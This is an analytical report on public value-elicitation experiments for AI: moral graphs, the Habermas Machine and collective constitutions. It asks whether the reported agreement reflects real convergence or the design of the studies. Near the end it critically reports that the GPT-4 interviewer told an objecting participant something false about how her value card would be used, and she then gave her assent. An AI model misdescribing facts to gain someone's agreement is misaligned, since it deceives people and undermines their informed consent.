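# Testing whether people agree on which values are wiser: moral graphs, AI-written consensus statements and public constitutions

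## What these experiments ask, and what would count as convergence

Since 2023, several research groups have run experiments in which members of the public state, judge or vote on values, and a fixed procedure combines their answers into one result. This report calls such a procedure structured elicitation, whether it uses interviews, votes, ratings, rounds of revision or a mixture of these. The result can be a map of which values people think are wiser than others, a statement that a small group endorses, or a list of principles for training an AI model. The researchers have reported high levels of agreement, including on divisive subjects such as abortion. It is still unclear whether people's values converge as they reflect or the design of the experiments produces the agreement, and the answer depends first on what the researchers asked.

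Researchers asked one American participant, for example, what ChatGPT should take into account when a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks it what to do. She replied that the girl should not have one, because life is sacred and abortion is murder. The interviewing chatbot described in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) then asked about a time when faith had guided a hard decision of her own. She recalled how frightened she had been at college when she thought she was pregnant. She would have had an abortion then, but her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind. From this the chatbot wrote a short text headed "Religious Adherence", about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She approved it only for Christian users, because she said encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would violate her own faith,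 and she kept to that condition through two further exchanges.

### Holding a value, accepting a text, judging a value wiser

In that conversation the participant gave an opinion about abortion, described a value she tries to live by, and agreed, with reservations, to wording that a machine had written. Later in the same study, participants judged whether one value was wiser than another. These four kinds of answer are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute about the experiments depends on distinguishing them.

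A held value is one that a person now acts on or claims as their own. Ordinary surveys try to measure held values. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the study above, cites the World Values Survey, whose organisers ask about 60,000 people whether they agree with statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith."

Acceptance means assenting to a text or a rule. People can accept a statement they would never have written themselves, because it is a fair compromise or because it is too vague to offend anyone. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) concede that their participants may endorse a group's statement as the outcome of a fair process without sharing all of its content.

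A wiser-value judgment is a person's answer to whether one value is wiser than another in a given situation, regardless of which one the person holds. (Klingefjord and colleagues give "wiser" a technical meaning, roughly that someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that situation.) A father who runs his household on discipline may still judge that awakening a child's curiosity is the wiser approach to homework, and he may also accept a school policy that recommends a bit of each. These answers are consistent, and a researcher who recorded only one of them would misdescribe his views.

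The Meaning Alignment Institute found that Republicans and Democrats brought up slightly different values in their interviews, yet in many cases agreed that some further value was wiser than either side's own. The Institute reads this as evidence that values conflict less than people think, which may be right. But the two sets of answers respond to different questions, "what matters to you here?" and "did this person become wiser?", so they can differ without anyone having changed their mind. To show that people changed their minds, a researcher has to ask them the same question before and after.

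### Agreement, convergence and artefact

Reported agreement is the level of assent a study measures, whatever its cause. Convergence is agreement that arises because people who started with different judgments reached the same one through better reflection, whatever the details of the procedure. A design artefact is agreement that one procedure produces but a different reasonable procedure would not.

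Suppose 80% of participants call value B wiser than value A after reading a story about a person who moved from A to B. The researchers then show other participants an equally well-written story about a person who moved from B to A. If 80% of those readers prefer A, the agreement came from the stories. If most still prefer B, the agreement has held after one change of procedure, and the case for convergence is a little stronger. Agreement in a single study can come partly from the stories and partly from shared judgment, so the practical question is usually how much of it would remain when the story is reversed.

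Agreement can also be neither of these, because people already agreed. Klingefjord and colleagues list "The AI should always do the right thing" among the statements that did well in one public vote on rules for AI. Almost any procedure would find support for that statement, but its supporters did not disagree about it beforehand, and it settles nothing they might disagree about.

The hardest part of the definition of convergence to pin down is "better reflection". Time to think, relevant facts and other people's reasons plausibly improve a judgment. But people can also reach the same answer because they are tired, swayed by a persuasive narrator or eager to please the researcher, and we can't tell which happened from the percentage who agree at the end of a study.

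Some proposals for AI depend on the distinction. Coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the idea that an AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" where those idealised wishes converge. If they diverge, the AI has little to act on. Klingefjord and colleagues offer their method as a more transparent alternative, in which people state what they care about instead of having a machine infer it from their behaviour.

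That alternative also needs convergence. Klingefjord and colleagues leave out comparisons where participants cannot agree which of two values is wiser, so if people disagreed often, the resulting target would give little guidance. If the agreement were an artefact of the design, the people who wrote the questions and the chatbot's instructions would have chosen the AI's values, but those values would be credited to the public.

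### Three families of study

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, ran its study in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the funding scheme, which chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. The Institute recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions for ChatGPT, about abortion, a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, or the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot interviewed each person and turned their answer into a values card, a short text that states a value as a list of things a person attends to when choosing. Participants then voted on which cards were wiser than which. Their votes produced a moral graph, a network of 85 cards joined by 100 arrows, or edges, each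 showing that participants judged one value wiser than another in a given context. When the researchers showed participants where their own card was in the graph, 89% thought its place was fair.

Google DeepMind's experiments concern British public policy, not the behaviour of AI. Tessler and colleagues published them in *Science* in October 2024. They trained a system to write group statements, texts that a small group, usually of five people, can jointly endorse. They tested it with 5,734 UK adults on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Part of the work was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who mirrored the UK population. The researchers named the system the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*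 (2026), Volpe rejects this use of Habermas, for whom consensus is a precondition of good discourse and not its goal. In the best-known comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather rules for a chatbot from the public. They announced the results in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (October 2023), and Huang, Liao and colleagues give the full account in a 2024 paper, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*. A sample of 1,002 US adults wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. The project produced a collectively sourced constitution (a list of principles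 for an AI model drawn from public proposals and votes) and a model trained on it. On the median statement, the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points.

*Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Polis with the Habermas Machine in its survey of earlier work. Polis groups voters into clusters to show how they disagree and was not built to produce consensus, whereas the Habermas Machine distils participants' views into one statement. Huang and colleagues used Polis's clusters to find the statements that every cluster tended to support.

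### Prompting, fine-tuning and constitutions

All three families use large language models, but in different places. These models are first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Later stages make them useful for particular jobs.

Prompting means giving a model written instructions along with the text it is to work on. The instructions shape that response but don't change the model itself. In the moral-graph study, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, conducted the interviews, drafted the cards and wrote the stories that participants read before voting, all under prompts the researchers wrote. A researcher can rewrite a prompt in minutes, so prompts are among the easiest things to vary when checking whether a result is an artefact of the study's design.

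Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on selected examples. The examples may be demonstrations of good answers, or comparisons in which people say which of two outputs is better. Engineers commonly use comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a second model, the reward model, on the comparisons to predict how much people will like an output, and then adjust the main model toward outputs with high predicted scores.

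The Habermas Machine contains two fine-tuned copies of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. According to the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, one copy writes a batch of candidate statements, for instance 32, from the opinions that group members have typed in, and the other predicts how each member would rank the statements. The system then runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings and shows the group the winner.

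Tessler and colleagues trained their AI system to write consensus statements that maximise endorsement. A high endorsement rating therefore mainly shows that the training worked, and is weak evidence that participants' values have converged. Shifts in participants' own positions on an issue are better evidence, because the researchers did not train the system to produce them.

A constitution, in this field, is a short list of written principles. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed, a language model picks which of two responses better fits a principle. Engineers then fine-tune a model on a large number of these picks, which replace many human comparisons. This method needs principles in a set form, so Huang and colleagues turned the public statement "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful". They included each principle independently of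 the others and left trade-offs to the model. So voters who agreed on the whole list had not agreed on what the model should do when two principles conflict.

Klingefjord and colleagues have a similar use in mind for the moral graph. A model would look up the highest-ranked card for the situation, and raters would score its responses against that card. The researchers leave the training to later work.

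### The steps of a study

For all their differences, the studies follow much the same sequence: fix the question, interview, write up, compare, count, check.

| Step | Moral graph | Habermas Machine | Public constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the question | Three hard questions for ChatGPT | UK policy questions, which a model drafted and researchers vetted | Which rules should an AI chatbot follow? |
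| Interview | Chat with GPT-4 about choices the person has made | No interview; each person has five minutes to write an opinion | No interview; people vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own |
| Write up | GPT-4 drafts a card, the participant corrects it, and near-identical cards merge | The model writes group statements and revises them after critiques | Researchers remove, reword and merge statements |
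| Compare | "Did the person in this story become wiser?" | Rate and rank the statements | Agree, disagree or pass |
| Count | An edge needs majority support; a ranking method then finds the top cards | Ranked-choice election | Bridging rule with a cut-off |
| Check | Survey of participants | Positions before and after; comparison groups | Tests of two models with different constitutions |

The ranking method listed under "Count" for the moral-graph study is PageRank, which was designed to rank web pages and raises a card's score when it beats other cards that did well. The bridging rule, also listed there, favours statements with support across opposed groups over statements with the most votes. Either method can rank a different value first than a plain majority would.

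Choices made at the early steps limit the results. Participants in the moral-graph study vote on cards that a model wrote, about situations that the researchers picked. If a card leaves out a qualification, no method of counting votes can restore it. The participant in the abortion interview said three times that her value applied only to Christians, but the "Religious Adherence" card in the transcript omits that condition. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Palomo Hernández makes the related argument that an AI mediator's optimisation target, training data and aggregation method each reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

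The studies differ most in the last step. Tessler and colleagues recorded people's positions before and after the sessions, and had other groups read one another's opinions without a group statement, which gives some evidence of what caused the change. Huang and colleagues compared the behaviour of two models, which tests the training more than the voters' agreement. Klingefjord and colleagues relied on a survey straight after the session, although many teams in OpenAI's grant programme found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. Klingefjord and colleagues also put the abortion question to a separate sample of 300 Americans on Polis, and compared how participants in the two processes rated their experience. Checking whether the two processes put the same values on top would test convergence more directly.

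## Deciding what "wiser" means before asking

A researcher can't interpret a yes to the moral-graph question, "Did the person in this story become wiser?", without deciding beforehand what would make that answer correct.

Klingefjord and colleagues say that a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they learn to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context. The definition also includes the reason they no longer need B. For example, A may have clarified what was really important about B, or balanced B adequately with other important values.

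Under this definition, one value is wiser than another only for a particular person in a particular situation. The words "for example" leave the list of reasons open. People give up values for many reasons, including boredom and social pressure, and the definition does not specify which ones to exclude.

The definition is attractive because it needs no ultimate moral principle, such as a rule to maximise pleasure. A change in a person's values can count as learning if the new value improves on the old one.

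In an earlier plan, the Meaning Alignment Institute's post *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an edge meant that one value was "more comprehensive" than another, so that a model could consider that value alone instead of both. By the time of the study, the researchers had replaced "more comprehensive" with "wiser" and added the stories.

### Charles Taylor and epistemic gain

The part of the definition about clarifying comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who uses the phrase "epistemic gain" for a change that leaves a person understanding more. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, he asks how one person could reason another out of a moral view when they share no standard for settling the matter.

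He takes his model from the history of science, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. Theories based on inertia solved the puzzle and explained why the Aristotelians had been stuck. Someone who switches from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's can plausibly describe the change as a gain in understanding, but nobody can do the same for the reverse change.

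Taylor thinks some personal changes justify themselves even more directly. His example is Pete, an eldest child who screams at his parents and resents his younger siblings. Pete half-consciously believes the eldest is owed more, though he would never defend this aloud. Once he recognises the belief, he can't go on holding it. He is confident he has grown, because he knows the change came from clearing up a confusion.

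We usually call a change an improvement because the new view does better on some test. In Pete's case, we instead trust the new view because we know the change removed an error. Taylor's examples of such errors are contradictions, confusions and neglecting a relevant factor.

He also accepts that showing Y improves on X doesn't show that Y is correct, or show anything about a third view Z. He doesn't think reason can settle every dispute, and he opens the essay with the abortion debate, where neither side seems able to move the other from its starting intuitions.

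### Ruth Chang and more comprehensive values

The part about balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, whose *All Things Considered* (2004) asks what people are doing when they weigh several considerations and judge one option better overall. A hiring committee might find one philosopher more original and another clearer and more sensitive to history, yet agree that the first is the better candidate. Chang suggests that the committee is relying on a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, which includes originality and clarity and determines how much each counts. She thinks many such values have no name.

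Klingefjord and colleagues borrow this idea but change it considerably. Chang compares options, such as candidates, careers or lunches, and does not ask which of two values is wiser. The smaller values also still matter in her account. A committee that chooses by philosophical talent still has to consider clarity, because clarity is part of talent. But under the moral-graph definition, a person who has the wiser value no longer needs the old one.

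The two accounts are compatible if the new card includes the considerations on the old one. The Meaning Alignment Institute explained in its early post that some values make it unnecessary to consider others, either by containing them or by specifying how to balance them. If the new card drops the old considerations, Chang's account doesn't support it.

According to Okapal, Chang holds that a single comprehensive value settles each choice, and *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* disputes her defence of that view. The moral graph can rely on a weaker claim, since it needs balancing values for only some conflicts.

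Chang raises a bigger problem for counting votes when she argues that two people can agree on the principle or purpose behind a choice and still disagree about which option it favours. The committee members may all want the best philosopher but disagree about how much originality should count. Similarly, two participants may both vote for a card about balancing a woman's faith with her autonomy and then give her opposite advice.

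### Discipline and curiosity

Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the definition with the parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework. Participants agreed that, when motivation is the problem, encouraging curiosity is wiser than instilling discipline. The researchers explain this by saying that both values serve the same underlying good, such as a sense of achievement, and that curiosity serves it more effectively.

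By the paper's own definition, this parent should no longer need discipline. But the curiosity card lists moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide people towards their passions. It leaves out routine and effort, which a boy who loves astronomy still needs to learn his spellings. Since the new card doesn't contain the old one, the case for calling it wiser has to rest on Taylor's idea that the parent now understands discipline better.

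The story that participants read gives weak support for that. In the steps before the story, GPT-4 wrote that curiosity can be a more powerful driver than "discipline alone", which is compatible with needing both. The finished story goes further. Its narrator used to force himself through routines until he was exhausted. After talking to a friend about astronomy, he found himself reading about it for hours without needing discipline. A reader can be glad for him and still think a ten-year-old needs a fixed time for homework.

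"More effectively" is also a problem. If curiosity is wiser because it is a better route to achievement, the comparison is between two means to an end. But Klingefjord and colleagues define values as the criteria in a choice that are not merely instrumental. A parent who values self-control for its own sake would say the story hasn't clarified her value, because it leaves out what she cares about.

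### Two values that are merely different

The parenting example has a third value, fostering a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues say participants found neither this value nor curiosity better than the other. They call a move between the two a "shift in focus", meaning that a person decides something fundamentally different is important, and they designed their procedure to exclude such moves.

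It is hard to exclude such cases using "no longer need" alone. A father who comes to care most about peace at home may stop choosing by curiosity altogether, and in that sense he no longer needs it. His reason rules the case out, because peace at home neither clarifies curiosity nor balances it with something else. But participants could answer only yes, no or not sure, so the researchers did not learn their reasons.

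Both philosophers would count some shifts in focus as gains. Chang separates the question of what should matter in a situation from the question of how to weigh it. She describes a colleague who discusses ideas with students for his own enjoyment and fails to see that their needs matter too. If he came to see this, he would attend to something quite different, and most people would say he had become wiser. His failure also fits the error Taylor describes, neglecting a relevant factor.

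Klingefjord et al. could reply that the colleague does meet their definition, because he has learned to balance his enjoyment against his students' needs. That seems right, but then the father can say that he has learned to balance curiosity against peace at home. Almost any new concern can be described as better balance, so whether a story meets the definition depends largely on how its writer words it.

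### The convert who is sure either way

The woman in the abortion interview went through such a change when her maturing faith turned her against abortion. By the definition, her religious value is wiser for her, because she no longer chooses by the concerns that guided her at college and would say that her faith showed her what was important.

Another woman might grow up looking to scripture for every decision, then learn to trust her own conscience and become pro-choice. She would also think she had matured, and she would meet the definition just as well. The two judgements don't contradict each other, because each belongs to one person. The difficulty comes when researchers build one graph for everyone, because they have to draw the arrow one way or the other, or leave it out.

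Taylor's test for such cases is whether someone could tell the reverse story just as plausibly. Nobody can do this for Galileo, but a competent novelist or a language model could write either story about these two women.

His other test is to look for the error that the change removed. Pete could not keep his belief once he had noticed the error in it. Each of the two women can name an error in her old self, perhaps selfishness for one and blind deference for the other, but their disagreement is about whether these were errors.

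Levy (2000), in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, takes the objection further. He argues that all the evidence from transitions is compatible with relativism, roughly the view that no moral outlook is better than another except by its own standards. He adds that even if Taylor's arguments worked, they would not show that a person who kept rejecting the better practice was irrational. Gracia Calandín, in *Charles Taylor*, takes the opposite side, presenting Taylor's transitional arguments as part of a case against relativism in ethics.

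Researchers can look for Taylor's asymmetry by also testing each story in reverse, without settling this dispute. Levy could still answer that the result shows which outlook the readers already share, and he would have a good point if they all came from one country.

### Judging the person and judging the value

The formal definition of "wiser" describes someone who has learned to choose by a new value and can tell whether they still need the old one. Most participants have not made the change they are voting on. They judge a fictional character, and the researchers record the answer as a judgement about two values.

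These judgements can differ. A reader may think the exhausted astronomy enthusiast was right to drop his routines, because they were making him miserable, and still think discipline is the wiser value for most people. Another reader may prefer the value a character ends up with but think he is no wiser, because he adopted it to please a friend.

Politeness widens the gap between agreeing that a person became wiser and thinking others should adopt the same values. When a narrator says he realised something, a generous reader takes his word for it. A devout reader might say that a woman who left the church became wiser "for her", meaning that she now lives more honestly by her own standards. That is a legitimate yes, since the definition is relative to a person, but it is a poor basis for telling a chatbot how to advise the next Christian girl who writes to it.

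Klingefjord and colleagues describe the "wiser than" relation in two ways. Their formal definition is about what one person considers wiser. In an earlier passage, they write that many people would think someone who moved from one value to the other had learned something. That version is closer to the question they put to participants, but it replaces the experience of making that change with an outsider's opinion.

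Researchers could find out how much this matters by asking readers two more questions after each story. The first is whether the old value would have drawn attention to anything the new one misses, which checks whether the person really no longer needs the old value. The second is whether the reader would want most people in that situation to make the same change.

### What participants may mean by "wise"

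Klingefjord and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't guarantee that participants use "wiser" in the sense they intend. They wrote the stories to suggest that sense, which they say makes participants more likely to use it. Elsewhere they write that, for most people, the word "wisdom" gives the right intuitions for comparing values. They did not test this claim, though much depends on it.

In everyday English, people call someone wise for being patient, experienced, moderate, kind or at peace with life. The astronomy enthusiast ends the story happier than he began, so a reader who associates wisdom with contentment will say that he became wiser, regardless of whether curiosity clarifies discipline.

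On another screen in the study, participants judged wisdom without a story. They saw cards from the question they had chosen mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones they thought wise to apply in their situation. They selected cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time.

Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But participants may have judged how wise a card sounded without thinking much about the situation, which the definition makes essential. The software had also chosen cards that resembled each participant's own value, which could have evened out the figures.

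A small pilot study could separate these senses. Researchers might ask a few dozen people to explain their votes in their own words. They could also include a well-written story about a parent who moves from valuing curiosity to valuing a healthy family environment, and ask whether the parent became wiser. Under the definition the correct answer is no, so if most readers say yes, they are using a looser sense of "wiser", probably in their other votes as well.

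Another option is to ask half the participants whether the person in the story still needs the old value, without using the word "wiser." If the two halves produce different graphs, the choice of word accounts for part of the result.

### What each question can support

The three families of study put different questions to people, and only the moral-graph question mentions wisdom.

| Question | What a yes supports | What it leaves open |
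|---|---|---|
| Did the person in this story become wiser? | This change of values looked like a gain, in this situation | Whether the voter holds either value, or wants others to make the change |
| Do you personally agree with this statement? | The voter accepts this text | Whether the voter would prefer another text, or reads this one as others do |
| Do you agree with this rule for a chatbot? | The voter supports the rule | What the chatbot should do when the rule conflicts with another |

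Asking which value is wiser has the clear advantage of making people compare values. People can agree with both honesty and kindness without saying which should give way, but they take a side when they vote on a change from one to the other. The answer is still only comparative, as Taylor's argument would lead us to expect. A manager who stops shouting at his staff and starts ignoring them may have improved without becoming a good manager.

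Asking people whether they personally agree has a different strength, because researchers can ask before and after a discussion and measure how much each person's view has changed. They can't get a "before" answer to the wiser question as Klingefjord and colleagues put it, because people can't judge the character until they have read the story.

Small differences in wording matter even among agree-or-disagree questions. For their comparison on Polis, Klingefjord and colleagues asked one sample to help pick rules for a chatbot, and another to say what ChatGPT should consider when answering the girl who is thinking about an abortion. People who disagree about abortion can easily agree that a chatbot should consider both her faith and her health, but they would find it harder to agree on a rule about what it should tell her.

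The word "wise" also turns people's attention away from their own interests, which is partly why the Meaning Alignment Institute chose it. Its early post explains that asking for wise suggestions discourages people from choosing whatever suits them or their group, and that asking for more comprehensive values assumes a balance from which everyone gains. The Institute therefore warns against using the process to decide who should win and who should lose. Landlords and tenants might agree unanimously that a landlord who came to care about his tenants' lives had become wiser, and still disagree as much as ever about the rent.

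## Interviewing people and writing their values down

In the moral-graph study, values have to be written down before anyone can judge whether one is wiser than another. GPT-4 does most of the writing, after a short interview with each participant.

### The question and the follow-ups

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted divisive subjects, and they let each participant choose one of the three questions for ChatGPT, which were about the Christian girl's abortion, the boy's homework and the January 6 weapons. The full sample matched the US population, but the people who chose abortion may not have, because those with strong views or personal experience had more reason to pick it.

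In its first message, the chatbot asks for help working out how ChatGPT should respond to the user, and then asks what "should be considered in the response". If someone answers only the first request, for example with "tell her to keep the baby", the chatbot uses the rest of the interview to steer them towards the second. The Meaning Alignment Institute designed the interview this way because it expects people always to disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but to agree much more on the "slightly more abstract" question of what the model should take into account.

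People rarely describe their values as things they pay attention to. Most participants began with goals, rules or slogans, so the researchers gave GPT-4 four ways to follow up. Suppose a participant answers the homework question with "children need rules". The chatbot can ask what she pays attention to when she makes a similar choice herself, such as setting a bedtime. It can also ask what good thing the rules are meant to make possible. If she has no answer, it can ask about a time when she lived by this value or, if she can't think of one, about someone she admires and what that person would notice.

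Asking what a rule makes possible assumes that the rule serves some further good, as a bedtime does. But some religious people think God's commands bind them whether or not they can see the purpose, so their only honest answer is the command itself.

### What a values card contains

The chatbot is designed to identify attentional policies, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as criteria that a person pays attention to when making a choice. The idea comes from research on how people search through options, keeping some and rejecting others. Their attention during the search gives a clue to the criteria they are using.

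A card titled "Honest Exchange" shows the format. A short summary describes someone who notices how their words could be misinterpreted, speaks carefully and invites the other person's view. Below it is a list of four attentional policies:

- precise phrasings, so that the other person can engage with the intended meaning
- details that do justice to a complicated topic
- opportunities to acknowledge the limits of one's own knowledge
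- openings for the other person to share what they know

A woman who lives by this card and has to tell a friend that his business plan is weak would look for exact words and ask what he knows about the market. Another card, "Embodied Authenticity", lists bodily sensations of openness or constriction and chances to speak from the heart even when it feels risky. Someone who lives by that card might blurt it out. Both people would say they value honesty, so a survey question about "honesty" would count them as agreeing.

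In a 2024 talk, Klingefjord made the same complaint about "freedom", which can mean entirely different things to two people who both endorse it. He is right, and the card format is strong here because it can reveal disagreements that a single word would hide.

Klingefjord and colleagues want a card to include only criteria that are more than instrumental, meaning that they connect the choice to something the person wants to uphold, honour or cherish. Their example is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. You need a place that is open, and you may also want one that allows for intimacy, but only intimacy reflects something you care about beyond getting dinner. They admit in a footnote that the distinction is a bit vague. A parent may watch his son's grades because he wants the boy to get into a good school, or because he thinks that doing your work properly is part of being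 a decent person. If he only mentions grades, GPT-4 has to ask for his reason or guess it.

Once the chatbot has a list, it is supposed to check that the items matter to the participant in this way. A second prompt then turns the list into a card, and the participant can ask for changes until satisfied.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that cards listing what to look for when acting on a value are harder to fake than slogans, because people only learn what to look for by acting on the value regularly. That would be a good argument if participants wrote the lists themselves, but GPT-4 can write a convincing list for a value the participant has never lived by. The method therefore relies on participants to notice mistakes in a text they did not write, an ability that other researchers have tested directly.

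### Matching new cards to old ones

The researchers also need to know when two people have the same value, so that the graph doesn't fill up with near-copies. They start with an empty pool of cards. After each interview, the software writes a new card but doesn't immediately show it to the participant. It first looks for similar cards in the pool by converting each card's attentional policies into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finding the cards whose numbers are closest. It ignores titles and summaries. A language model then decides whether any of these cards expresses the same value, which requires that all four of these conditions hold:

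1. Someone following one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other.
2. A person who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
3. The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
4. The people behind the cards would see any difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree to update both.

If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card instead of the one from their own interview, and answers a question about how well the existing card represents what they care about. If there is no match, the new card goes into the pool.

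These conditions are strict as written, but two of them depend on how people would react, which the model itself predicts. The newcomer gets a say, but nobody asks the earlier participant, whose card now stands for both of them, whether the newcomer's meaning is also hers. Arrival order also matters, because the first person to express a value sets the wording for everyone who matches it later.

The pool ended with 85 cards from 500 participants. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one, and those conversations produced 20 distinct values. So the matching didn't reduce everyone's answers to a handful of cards. But each match merges two people's answers into one shared value before anyone has voted, so a looser matching rule would make the public look more united.

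### What the percentages measure

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants in their American sample got as far as a values card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". This figure is a completion rate and doesn't come from a survey question. It eases one concern in the Meaning Alignment Institute's early post, which warned that the interview might favour people who are educated, fluent in English or used to introspection. The researchers don't describe the other 3%, about 15 people, who may include those whose views fitted the format worst.

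The paper also reports that 95% of participants felt their deduplicated value represented them well. Participants who received a match were judging somebody else's card without seeing the one the software had written for them. Their answers show that they found the match acceptable, but not whether anything was lost in the matching.

The abstract also reports that 89.1% of participants "felt well represented by the process". The paper quotes one related question from the survey after the session: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or above as agreement. The question covers both the participant's own card and the cards they voted for, so a yes could refer mainly to either.

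This is good evidence that people recognised themselves in the cards. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also asked what the cards left out, because a person can feel that a card represents her well and still think it omits the most important thing she said.

### "Only with fellow Christians"

The researchers published one full interview, with the participant who told the girl, "You would be committing murder." A language model rated the opening answers for ideology, and hers scored highest of any on the abortion question. That makes her interview a hard case for the method, and the researchers deserve credit for choosing it.

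The chatbot asked her for a personal story. She replied with a commandment, "Thou shalt not kill", and said it makes no exception for babies. The chatbot asked again, and she described her pregnancy scare at college. It asked what she paid attention to when she looked back, and she said she now thinks about how others would feel instead of focusing on herself. She also said the Bible tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both in nearly the same words.

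The conversation had moved from what the girl should do to how the participant makes her own decisions. The card, "Religious Adherence", instead described what ChatGPT should do for a user.

| What she said | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| The girl should not have an abortion, because it is murder | Nothing |
| The baby feels pain and has a soul | Nothing |
| The Bible guides Christians in almost any circumstance | Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide decisions, and actions that fit those beliefs |
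| She thinks about how others would feel | Nothing |
| At college she was scared and did not consider the full outcome | Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs |
| Nothing about loyalty or blessing | Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles |

The transcript doesn't show whether GPT-4 made up the last item for her or whether she was looking at a card from the pool, written from another person's interview.

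She answered "Yes exactly", but only for Christian users, because she would not encourage other faiths. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users. It added that ChatGPT would respect other users' beliefs in the same way, which she had just objected to. She said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then told her that the purpose was to understand how her values might guide ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, and asked again. She accepted the card, but "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

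The chatbot described the study to her incorrectly. The Meaning Alignment Institute wants to build one model that works for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures, using a shared graph that includes her card. GPT-4 may have improvised the reassurance, but her final agreement depended on it. Anyone running a study like this should have a person read the interviews where a participant objects, and should treat agreement based on a false reassurance as a refusal until someone has explained the study accurately and asked again.

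The card keeps her view that faith should guide a believer's decisions, which she had stated repeatedly and recognised in the card at once. It leaves out her verdict on abortion and her reason for it. It also leaves out her condition, which changes the meaning of what remains, because a card about helping users to follow "their religious beliefs" supports helping a Muslim to follow Islam, which she had called a lie. The user in the abortion scenario is a Christian, so the card might do what she wanted there, but the researchers hope that cards will carry over to other situations.

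Each edge in the moral graph has a context, such as "When advising someone in distress", which limits where the comparison applies. A condition like "when the user is a Christian" could go there, but a language model writes the contexts from the scenarios, and participants can't add conditions themselves.

Her card ended up in a part of the graph about religion, under a winning value called "Faith-anchored personal growth". That value asks ChatGPT to consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a further step away from ideology, and say that in 89% of cases people whose card lost endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. Elsewhere they describe the same 89% as people who thought their card's position was fair, but someone can think that and still prefer her own card. The researchers don't say how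 this participant answered. A person who looks to the Bible for the answer may not want a chatbot to refer other Christians to their own conscience.

### The case that slogans hide agreement

Klingefjord and colleagues think that many conflicts over values are illusory because one side is defending a slogan rather than a value. They call a statement such as "Defund the Police" ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. People adopt such statements for different reasons. One person may oppose hierarchy at work because she wants the powerless to be heard, another because he thinks large hierarchies are inefficient, and a third because his friends oppose it. The first two people's opposition rests on different values, and the third's may not rest on any.

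The Meaning Alignment Institute suggests that people with opposed slogans may have compatible values. Someone who says "Talk to the local religious leader" may want the girl to have wise mentors, while someone who says "Her body, her choice" may be thinking that people have to live with the decisions they make. These two could easily accept each other's reasons. The Institute adds that the World Values Survey has no questions about why people lean towards faith or science, so it would miss this kind of agreement.

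Some evidence beyond the examples supports this. In the Institute's survey, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did. Klingefjord and colleagues also found no correlation between the ideology ratings of people's opening answers and how well they later felt their values expressed what they cared about. So people who began with slogans did not, on the whole, feel tricked by the interview. But nearly everyone gave a high rating, which would make any correlation hard to detect.

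The Institute also concedes in a footnote that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, and that in those cases the chatbot tends to find something else that really matters to the participant. If the card records that instead, we can't learn anything about the dispute over the rule from agreement on the card. The Institute doesn't say how often this happens.

### The case that the format removes the dispute

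People may instead agree on the cards because the interview removed whatever they disagreed about. Much of the support for this explanation comes from the Institute's own early post, which describes the interview as a filter. When participants bring "bad values" such as white supremacy, the chatbot is supposed to look for a relatable motivation underneath, such as "protecting my community". According to the post, the model's wording should make it easier for people of different ideologies to embrace the same card.

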